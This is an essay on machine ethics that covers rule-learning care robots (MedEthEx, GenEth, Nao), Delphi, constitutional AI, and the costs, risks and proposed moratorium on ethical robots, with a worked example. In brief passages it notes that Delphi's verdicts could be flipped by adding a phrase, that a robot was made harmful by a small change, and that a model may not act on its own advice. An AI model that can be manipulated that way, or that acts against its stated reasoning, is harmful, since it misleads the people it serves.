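The health worker should challenge a refusal only if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient makes it with enough understanding, without pressure from others, and without inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

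Giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results would not have worked, as two of the four cases show. Suppose the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy are positive numbers H, B and A. Getting the antibiotic case right requires 3A > 4(H + B), and getting the chemotherapy case right requires H + B > A. Together these imply 3A > 4A, which is impossible because A is positive. The learned rule treats a fully autonomous refusal more like a veto than a large weight.

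The problem has only 18 possible cases, because a refusal is either fully autonomous or not, and the harm and the lost benefit can each be none, some or severe. The program learned a rule from four training cases that covered the other 14. In nine of the 18, the refusal is fully autonomous, so the rule is to accept it whatever the consequences. The only difficulty in those nine is finding out whether the patient really understands and is free of pressure, and MedEthEx leaves that to the person answering its questions.

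Anderson and colleagues started with an adviser because a human could supply the facts and would still make the decision, and because the program could withhold an answer on questions where experts disagreed. An adviser might even be all that a patient is owed if there is a nurse to consult it, but a robot that works alone has to supply the scores itself.

### Learning from more cases

A later program, GenEth, helps ethicists work out rules for other subjects. It starts without a list of duties. An ethicist describes a case, says which of two actions is better and names the features that matter (Anderson and Anderson 2014, *GenEth*). If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist must add a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale.

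One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. At the start, the program's rule is so loose that every action counts as better than every other. The ethicist then enters a case in which the driver steers around an object into a clear lane, and says the car should leave him alone. The two options differ only in how much they respect the driver's autonomy, so the program tightens the rule on that point until it no longer favours taking control. In the next case, a driver keeps drifting out of his lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over even though this overrides him. The program narrows its earlier condition and adds another, that an action is better if it does more to keep the car in its lane.

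After six cases the rule had five conditions, any one of which was enough to make an action preferable. One was still that the action keeps the car in its lane better than the alternative does. Another was that it does more to prevent imminent harm to a person. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the driver swerves across the line to avoid him. If the car took control, it would stay in its lane and hit him. The first condition makes taking control preferable and the second makes leaving the driver in control preferable, so the rule ranks each action above the other. Yet the Andersons' first requirement for an ethical theory is consistency, which rules out calling the same action both right and wrong.

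A seventh case would probably remove this contradiction, and the Andersons acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything such a car would have to do. But somebody has to think of the seventh case before the car encounters it. The Andersons wanted general rules because designers can't list every situation in advance, but a rule learned from examples still depends on how well the designers chose them.

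To test GenEth's rules, the Andersons put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists. The questions covered medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or about 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. Matching ethicists is a higher standard than the test Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed, in which the machine only had to pass for an ordinary human. However, one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without her answers, the figure is 95 out of 112, or about 85%. The panel was also small, and about 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from.

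The ethicists disagreed most about patients refusing treatment. The Andersons say that systems are less likely to be used in this area because it is so ethically sensitive, and they find the clearer agreement in other areas reassuring. This is reasonable if firms keep their machines to those other areas, but a care robot that brings tablets will soon have patients who refuse them.

### A robot with tablets to deliver

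In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons describe programming Nao, a small humanoid robot, with a rule like MedEthEx's. They believed it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. Nao could find a patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to her and email an overseer if she refused it.

A doctor first told the robot when the patient should take the drug, how much harm missing it could do and how soon, and how much good the drug could do and when that benefit would be lost. The robot used these figures to calculate how the scores changed over time. If missing a tablet could cause a stroke by the afternoon, the case for calling someone would quickly grow stronger. If the tablet was a mild painkiller, the robot might remind the patient and then leave her alone. This is an improvement on a timer that treats every tablet alike, and the robot can give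 its reasons.

The later version had more to do. Slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, show a care robot choosing among six actions by scoring each against seven duties. In their worked example, three of the duties (preventing harm, avoiding a lack of interaction and preventing immobility) score zero for every action. These are the scores for the other four, with an added column for their plain sum:

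| Action | Keeping commitments | Staying ready for use | Good to the patient | Respect for autonomy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge its battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind the patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

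The robot reminds the patient. Addition alone would have produced a three-way tie between reminding her, charging its battery and looking for something useful to do. The learned principle breaks the tie, in effect by ranking the commitment to remind her above the robot's battery and the good it might do elsewhere at that moment. Anyone who disagrees with this priority can point to the row and argue about it.

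The scores come from what the robot perceives. The slides list ten things it can register, including a low battery, the time for a reminder, a refusal, an ignored warning and a patient who has not moved for a long time. The list does not include whether the patient is confused. According to the Scientific American article, the robot assumes that its patient is a competent adult. But the woman with the evening tablets may be lucid or may be worse than yesterday, and whether she is competent matters most in her case.

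Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* that the team later ran the system on both a simulated and a real robot. A care agency could probably meet the conditional duty with a robot like this in the home of someone whose doctor regularly confirms that she is competent. The agency couldn't do so on a dementia ward. More cases for the learning program wouldn't help there, because the robot already has the rule but lacks confirmation that the patient is competent.

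### Predicting consequences and learning from text

Alan Winfield's robot chose its moves by predicting the harm they would lead to, rather than by following a list of duties. In his group's experiments, small wheeled robots stood in for people, and one of them would move towards a hole it couldn't detect. The ethical robot could detect the hole, and it drove across to block the other robot's path. This worked well with one robot in danger. When two approached the hole at once, the ethical robot sometimes saved one of them, but at other times it kept switching between them until it was too late to save either.

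The robot failed because it kept reconsidering its choice as it moved, and small changes in position made first one rescue and then the other look better. If its designers had programmed it to stick to its first choice, it would have saved somebody more often. The two people had equal claims to rescue, so it didn't matter which one it chose. This looks more like an ordinary design fault than a deep moral failure, but people would still have died because of it. A machine can have an acceptable principle and accurate predictions and still do harm because of how its designers combined them.

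Other researchers tried to build systems that learn morality from what people say. The Scientific American article mentions a 2005 proposal by Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki for "democracy-dependent algorithms", which would search the web for what people had considered acceptable. Delphi, the network that gave verdicts on situations its users typed in, was a later and much more powerful version of this idea, trained on a large collection of moral judgments by people in the United States. It handled many everyday situations sensibly, including ones it had never seen. But users soon found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everyone happy" could turn a condemnation into approval, a change that would not so easily sway someone who understood why the act was wrong.

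Developers of today's language models start with a network trained to predict text from a vast amount of writing, which includes both good and bad advice. They then train it to follow principles they have written in ordinary language. In one such method, constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model drafts an answer, criticises it using a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model also compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles, and the developers use these choices to reward it in further training.

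This is nearly the reverse of what the Andersons did, which was to start with cases and derive a rule that anyone could read. A developer starts with readable rules and produces a network that nobody can read in the same way. Training makes the network more likely to give answers that fit the principles, but the network doesn't look up a principle and apply it the way MedEthEx does. The Andersons preferred their method partly because they could trace each decision to a condition in the rule, and each condition to the cases behind it.

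Howard reports a reply to this kind of complaint, which is that people also act mostly from habit and make up their reasons afterwards if someone asks, so we shouldn't demand more of machines. This has some merit, but we usually know other things about a person we trust with a patient, such as how she behaved in her last job and what she stands to lose. We know less about a new machine, so its explanation matters more.

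The difference also affects how much a good test result shows. A model might advise a nurse to accept a patient's religious refusal because many discussions in its training data end that way, without taking into account whether this patient knows what he is refusing. The advice would be right, but the model would not have shown moral competence, which means giving the right answer for the right reasons. To check for that competence, a tester could write each of the Andersons' 18 cases as a new story and then change one thing at a time. If the treatment would prevent serious harm, the advice should change when a well-informed refusal becomes a misinformed one. It should stay the same when only the patient's name or the order of the options changes.

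Even a model that passed might not act on its own advice, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. But unlike Nao, language models can take in what a patient says, including her reasons for refusing and signs that she has lost track of the day. A designer might have a language model propose the scores and an explicit rule choose the action, so that a nurse could see which score was wrong when something went badly. A wrong score would still lead to a wrong action, so the designer would have to find out how often that happened before leaving the robot alone with anyone.

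### Whose morality?

Even if engineers could build any morality into a machine, people would still disagree about which one to choose. Allen replies that the disagreement looks worse than it is because philosophers are drawn to hard cases, where they can test their theories. Whatever their theory or religion, people agree that it is bad to stab the stranger sitting next to you on the train. He admits that people can still disagree a lot about what counts as a harm and when it is acceptable to cause one. The Andersons add that a robot with a limited job needs only the morality that job requires, and that people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

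Suppose a care robot is tidying a bedroom and finds £200 in a drawer. No moral theory with many followers would let the robot give the money to the agency that owns the robot, so Allen is right about this case. But its designers could simply forbid it to take money. Agreement tends to be widest in cases like this, where a fixed rule is enough and a machine has little need for its own judgment.

The objection has little force when people agree on what the robot should do once it has the facts. When the patient heads for the front door at three in the morning, nearly everyone would stop her if she were confused and let her out if the house were on fire. The hard part for the robot is knowing which is happening.

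The case of the man with the growth on his face is more contested, although the Andersons used it as an example of expert agreement. They say the doctor should try again because the man's refusal comes from depression and surgery could transform his life. Others might say that he has accepted how he looks, and that the people who rejected him should change. Both sides can accept all three duties and the learned rule but disagree about whether his refusal is fully autonomous, which is worth one point on the scale. If accepting the refusal scores 2 for autonomy instead of 1, the difference between the options rises to 3, and under the rule the doctor should accept it, however much surgery would have helped him. The patient who refuses the antibiotic also acts on a settled conviction, which will probably kill him, yet his refusal counts as fully autonomous. There may be a good reason to treat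 the two men differently, but whoever assigns the scores has to supply it because the rule doesn't contain it.

Agreement on principles can therefore hide disagreement about how to apply them, as Allen's caveat about harm suggests. The Andersons would leave contested decisions to people, which is sensible for the surgery because it can wait. Their policy is harder to follow when the robot must act before anyone can reach it, and it requires the robot to recognise that a case is contested. Experts can also agree and be wrong. Howard points out that most people once thought slavery natural and justified, and a machine trained by the experts of that time would presumably have learned the same view.

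People can settle some disagreements without finding out who is right. The Scientific American article imagines two residents of a care home who want the television remote at the same time. The robot gives it to the one who missed her programme the day before. Another home might prefer to let the majority choose, or whoever asked first, and its residents could vote on the rule. A patient could decide in advance how often the robot may remind her to take her medicine and whether it may tell her daughter if she refuses. Howard asks why we shouldn't value moral diversity among robots, within limits, if we value it among people. The limits would come from what others are owed. A resident may tell the robot to stop nagging her about her own tablets, but not to ignore the man in the next room when he calls for help.

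Leaving morality out of the robot wouldn't avoid the choice between a patient's autonomy and her safety. A robot that accepts every refusal puts her autonomy first, and one that reports every refusal to her doctor puts her safety first. The robot will do one or the other even if its makers never discussed the matter.

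## Costs, risks and the case for holding back

Stronger reasons can outweigh a pro tanto duty. Suppose engineers can build a care robot that responds well when someone refuses their tablets. A care agency might still be right not to buy it, either because the money would do more good elsewhere or because the robot's moral capacity would create new dangers.

### What moral capacity costs

Ryan Tonkens suggested that the billions of dollars needed to develop AMAs might be better spent on health care or public education. Formosa and Ryan answer that society can pay for both, and that we don't ask other fields of research to prove that they are the best use of resources. That is a fair defence of people who want to do the research. It gives less help to anyone who says that others have a duty to do it, because they would have to explain why this research should come before other ways of spending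 the money.

Ordinary safety work competes more directly for the money, since the same engineers often work on both. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky raised this issue about Winfield's experiments, in which the robot could not save everyone from the hole. Formosa and Ryan quote them as saying that making the robot more capable would have solved the problem, while making it "more ethical" would not. Formosa and Ryan call this a false choice because robots need both. They are right in principle, but a team with six months left may have to choose between a better fall detector and a better rule about refusals, and for many robots the fall detector will prevent more harm.

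Van Wynsberghe and Robbins go further and say that ethical reasoning appears to give robots "no critical or unique operational function". If so, any money spent on it is wasted. They seem to be wrong about some robots, such as the one whose patient heads for the front door at three in the morning, but they may well be right about most.

Moral capacity also limits what a product may do. A robot that sometimes refuses orders is worth less to an owner who wants obedience. Wallach acknowledged that industry tends to see ethical demands as an obstacle to innovation, but he thought moral capacity could open up new uses for intelligent machines. Worries about safety and liability keep firms from building some devices. If people could rely on a machine to choose well in a dilemma, firms could safely use it in more places.

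Better brakes allowed trains to run faster, but passengers on a faster train aren't necessarily safer, because the railway has used the improvement to gain speed. An agency might likewise use a robot's moral capacity to justify leaving it alone with patients who used to have a nurse. The patients could end up no safer, though the agency would have saved money. Wallach's claim also depends on people being able to rely on the machine, so new uses like this one support the claim only once someone has shown that the machine is reliable.

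Formosa and Ryan cite a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that every user of a self-driving car should pay a tax or buy compulsory insurance to cover the risks such cars impose on others. This would spread the cost of accidents across all users, whether or not they have one, but it wouldn't pay for the moral capacity meant to prevent accidents. That cost falls first on the maker, who will try to pass it on to buyers and may be tempted to sell moral capacity as an optional extra. But a buyer who chooses the cheaper model keeps the savings, while visitors to the buyer's house bear some of the risk. If the firm owes protection to both, it can't leave the choice to the buyer. No single firm has much reason to fund research that every firm can use, so governments or an industry levy should probably pay for it.

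### Failure and corruption

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, accept that there are good reasons to try to build ethical machines but also identify several risks. The machines may fail or fall into the wrong hands, crowd out other people's values, weaken human moral agency, or be moral patients themselves.

A machine that protects people has to work out what would harm them, and an attacker could use the same information. This is why Vanderelst and Winfield needed only a small change to turn an ethical robot into a harmful one in their demonstration. A good care robot would have information about which tablets the patient must not miss, when the nurse is away, and what usually persuades the patient to change her mind. A thief could use this information, as could a relative who wanted to inherit sooner.

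Failure without an attacker is probably more common and may be harder to notice. Everybody can see the mistake when a simple robot drops a tray, but a robot that misjudges a refusal may do so smoothly and give a plausible reason, which the family may accept for weeks.

One reply is that people can misuse any powerful machine. A robot strong enough to lift a patient can crush her with or without moral capacity, and without it the robot has nothing to stop it. The risk is therefore more a reason to improve security than to leave moral capacity out. Engineers can put limits on force and speed outside the software that makes moral judgments, so that corrupting that software doesn't remove them. They can also test whether the robot's reasons match its actions. These precautions cost money, and a firm that can't afford to protect a robot's moral software shouldn't install it.

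Formosa and Ryan also mention a much larger fear, that building ethical machines could bring us closer to a superintelligence that threatens human survival. Broad moral judgment seems to require common sense and an understanding of ordinary language, which may in turn require human-level intelligence. They reply that a narrow machine, such as a car that decides whom to avoid, needs neither common sense nor ordinary language, and that if human-level AI is coming anyway, we have a reason to learn first how to make it ethical. Language models have made the line between narrow and general machines less clear, since a care robot that uses one can talk with the patient about a refusal and about most other subjects. A firm can therefore no longer assume that the fear applies only to other firms' products.

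### Crowding out other values

Cave and colleagues argue that some moral duties may be impossible to reconcile, and that an AMA used around the world may implicitly favour the values of the team that built it. They call this "moral imperialism", though it can happen unintentionally. Suppose the designers of a care robot believe that a patient should always hear her diagnosis before her relatives do. In some families, the relatives expect to hear first and decide how to tell her. A nurse from abroad would learn this and might adapt, or at least argue about it with her colleagues. A robot sold in forty countries would follow its designers' rule in all of them, and after some years people might forget that families had done it differently.

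Designers could make the rule adjustable, but someone would then have to control the settings. Formosa and Ryan note that users, manufacturers or regulators could do this, and each choice has drawbacks. A controlling husband could set the robot to report his wife's telephone calls. Manufacturers have to please paying customers, who may want a machine that stays just inside the law, whereas acting morally often means keeping well clear of the legal limit. An agency might like a robot that called the nurse only as often as the agency's contract required.

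Regulators could prevent both abuses with a common standard. But a standard fixes one answer to disputed questions, and engineers who meet it may think they have dealt with morality. Regulators would probably do better to set only a legal minimum, much as nursing has a professional code, and leave the rest to local choice. The family could then decide who hears the diagnosis first if the patient had agreed, but the husband could not have his reports.

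### Weakening human judgment

Formosa and Ryan take seriously the worry that people will lose moral skills by handing decisions to machines, particularly in care work. But they point out that a single AMA in a laboratory deskills nobody, and that the danger depends on how many people use such machines and for which decisions. They add that people could still practise in their relationships and through novels, video games and virtual environments designed for moral training. Virtual training might work, since pilots keep up their skills in simulators, but airlines require pilots to do it, and nobody requires people to practise moral skills.

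Wallach described another way machines could weaken human judgment, even in people who keep their skills. A medical advice program leaves the decision to the doctor. But if the program is usually right and keeps a record of its advice, a patient's lawyer can use that record against a doctor who overruled it and was wrong. Doctors may start following the advice to protect themselves, and the program then makes the decisions in practice without anyone having agreed to that.

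This is a problem for the common proposal to start with programs that only advise and keep humans in charge. A hospital could reduce it by recording the doctor's reasons as well as the program's, and a court could refuse to accept following bad advice as a defence. If neither does so, keeping a human in charge may protect the patient less than it appears to.

### Using half-finished machines

One premise of Wallach and Allen's argument is that some moral capacity in an autonomous system is better than none. Someone who welcomes research on artificial moral agents (AMAs) can still doubt this premise once firms start selling the early results. Two imaginary products show why.

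A chief executive might buy a moral replica, an assistant trained to decide as she would. Her purpose would be to make many more decisions a day by her own standards, not to become a better person. Human managers already act for her, but they have their own consciences, and one might delay a plan that would pollute a river. The replica wouldn't, and it would probably cost less than he does. It has more moral capacity than an ordinary scheduling program, in the sense that it represents somebody's values, yet using it in place of managers removes a check on her power. A regulator could require publicly approved values, but it is often hard to tell which business decisions raise a moral question, and the seller would have a strong incentive to give her what she wanted.

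The other product is a moral calculator, which advises anyone who asks. You can check a pocket calculator by doing the sum by hand, because arithmetic has agreed rules. Moral advice has no comparable check, so a mistake could persist for a long time. A moral calculator can also narrow the question people consider. Someone who asks which bin is greenest for her paper cup may get a good answer and never wonder whether she needed the cup. If millions of people use the same moral calculator to save time and stop discussing such questions with each other, their moral intuitions may gradually shift to match its advice, and researchers studying human morality would then partly be studying the product's influence.

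That last step is speculative. Many people now use the same few language models to save time, but that doesn't necessarily mean they talk to one another less. Someone might ask a model about a quarrel with her sister and then have a better conversation with the sister.

Even so, the two products show a gap in the premise, which compares a machine that has some moral capacity with the same machine without it, one situation at a time. The harms here accumulate over many uses. Each piece of advice could be slightly better than what the user would have thought of alone, and the overall effect could still be bad. This matters most for advisers and replicas. The premise is more likely to hold for a robot that calls a nurse when a missed tablet is dangerous, because that robot has little influence on anyone's idea of right and wrong.

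### Makers who blame the machine

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky also object that talk of ethical robots helps makers to escape responsibility. Formosa and Ryan list them among those who regard such robots as mere artefacts whose developers or owners bear all the responsibility. Their paper's title says that the "ethical trap" is for roboticists, not robots, apparently in answer to a New Scientist headline about a robot "paralysed by choice of who to save". The robot's failure was a design fault that its makers could fix, though the headline makes it sound almost tragic.

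Formosa and Ryan cite evidence that people tend to treat robots as morally responsible even when they clearly are not. A firm that advertises its robot as having a conscience encourages this tendency, and could benefit from it without lying.

Formosa and Ryan answer that law and convention can settle who is responsible. A dog's owner may be responsible for what the dog does even if the owner doesn't fully control it, and a law could similarly make manufacturers or owners fully legally responsible for self-driving cars. They admit that this may not satisfy people who want to see a particular person punished.

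Their answer deals with compensation, provided that legislators pass the law despite any lobbying by firms. The objection is also mainly to a way of talking that a firm can drop, since the duty to build ethical robots doesn't require anyone to advertise them as ethical. The firm could give the robot the capacity to weigh a refusal, describe this in the manual as a feature with known limits, and accept liability for the results.

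### A worked comparison

How much these costs and risks matter depends on what the agency would do instead. Suppose a care robot faces 100 hard situations at night, such as a dangerous refusal or a patient at the front door. The numbers in this example are invented.

With no moral capacity, the robot handles 50 of the 100 situations badly. Moral capacity prevents 30 of those bad outcomes but causes 10 new ones, because the robot sometimes interferes when it should have left the patient alone. That leaves 30 bad outcomes. The agency could instead keep a nurse on call. The robot can reach her in 60 of the situations, and only 3 of those end badly. In the other 40, it does as badly as it would with no moral capacity.

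| What the agency provides | How the bad endings arise | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Robot without moral capacity | Half of all 100 situations | 50 |
| Robot with moral capacity | 20 remaining errors and 10 new ones | 30 |
| Robot without moral capacity, nurse on call | 3 of the 60 she deals with, 20 of the other 40 | 23 |
| Robot with moral capacity, nurse on call | 3 of the 60 she deals with, 12 of the other 40 | 15 |
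| No robot | None, but the patient loses the robot's help | 0 |

Moral capacity prevents 20 bad endings when the first two rows are compared, and someone might conclude from this that the agency plainly owes it to its patients. But the third row shows that a nurse on call prevents 7 more than moral capacity does. If the agency already has the nurse, adding moral capacity prevents a further 8. That is a real benefit, but those 8 have to justify the whole cost.

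More generally, if the robot can reach the nurse in r of the 100 situations, the number that end badly is 50 − 0.45r without moral capacity and 30 − 0.25r with it. The difference is 0.2(100 − r), so moral capacity adds less when the robot can reach the nurse more often. With r at 90, it prevents only 2 bad endings. The money might also prevent more bad endings if spent on nurses. If the price of the moral software would pay for enough nurses to raise r from 60 to 80, the simpler robot would have 14 bad endings, one fewer than the robot with both safeguards has when r is 60.

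The fourth row's total of 15 also depends on the robot with moral capacity calling the nurse as often as before, in 60 situations. If its makers are proud of its judgment, they may let it decide more for itself. If it calls her in only 28 situations, the total rises to 23 and the patients are no better off than with the simpler robot and the nurse, and with fewer calls than that they are worse off.

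Counting bad endings treats them as equally serious, but some may be worse than others. If each of the 10 new errors did three times as much harm as an old one, moral capacity alone would not reduce the total harm, since 20 + 3 × 10 = 50. A patient the robot wrongly locked in might also feel she had a stronger complaint than one it failed to help.

The last row looks best only because the table omits the robot's purpose. If the robot only tells the patient about the weather, the agency should withdraw it. If it gives her medicine at hours when nobody else would come, taking it away could cause more harm than all its mistakes, unless the agency sends a person instead. Formosa and Ryan mention the concern that care robots may be used to justify neglecting lonely old people, and an agency may already be neglecting them if it compares its robot only with having no carer at all.

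The agency owes its patients reasonable protection, which includes moral capacity in a robot only where that improves on the best alternative the agency could reasonably provide. A defender of the duty must therefore show that the ethical robot does better than that alternative, not just better than an unethical robot.

### A moratorium on sales

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that policy makers should place a moratorium on "the commercialization of robots claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". The moratorium would give academics time to study the problems while protecting buyers, other people who come into contact with the robots, and society at large. It would last until machine ethicists had produced better reasons for building AMAs than the ones van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject.

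The proposal wouldn't stop research, which people on nearly every side defend. Despite their disagreements, Poulsen (2019) and his co-authors agree that studying AMAs scientifically has considerable value. The argument against half-finished machines also allows for research, provided that scientists report the limits of their methods. The suggested moratorium would apply to practical use and last until citizens, politicians and scientists have agreed on rules.

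Objections to a ban on sales appeared in 2020, along with a presumptive case for allowing sales. If the trouble is that buyers may think a robot cares about them, the law has milder remedies than a ban. People also stake their happiness on naive advice from self-help books, and it isn't obvious that mistaking a safe machine for a moral one is more dangerous. The example of the woman fleeing in a car with a breathalyser doesn't show that machines which may face dilemmas should be illegal. Ignition locks already face that dilemma, and few people would ban them for it. A ban would also restrict engineers' choice of work and override the choices of buyers who know exactly what they are getting.

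The point about informed buyers is sound for people who choose their own robots. A healthy adult who wants a robot to nag him about his drinking should be able to buy one. But the patient in a care home didn't choose her robot, and neither did her visitors, so protecting them from somebody else's purchase isn't paternalism. The objections also show at most that firms are allowed to sell AMAs, not that they ought to.

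A more practical problem is that the moratorium, as worded, applies to robots "claiming" to reason ethically. A firm could comply by deleting the claim from its brochure and selling the same machine. That would end the misleading advertising, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins partly intend, but it wouldn't make anybody safer. The wording also makes it unclear whether a moratorium would now cover software agents trained to decline harmful requests.

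A moratorium that did remove the moral capacity could make things worse. If firms could still put autonomous robots in the same homes, the agency in the example would go from 30 bad endings to 50 (the second and first rows of the table). Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would reply that robots belong only where they can be safe without moral reasoning. In that case, the moratorium should restrict where robots may work unsupervised, whatever their makers say about them. The moratorium could end for each kind of robot and place once the firm had shown that patients do at least as well with the robot as with a simpler machine and a nurse on call.
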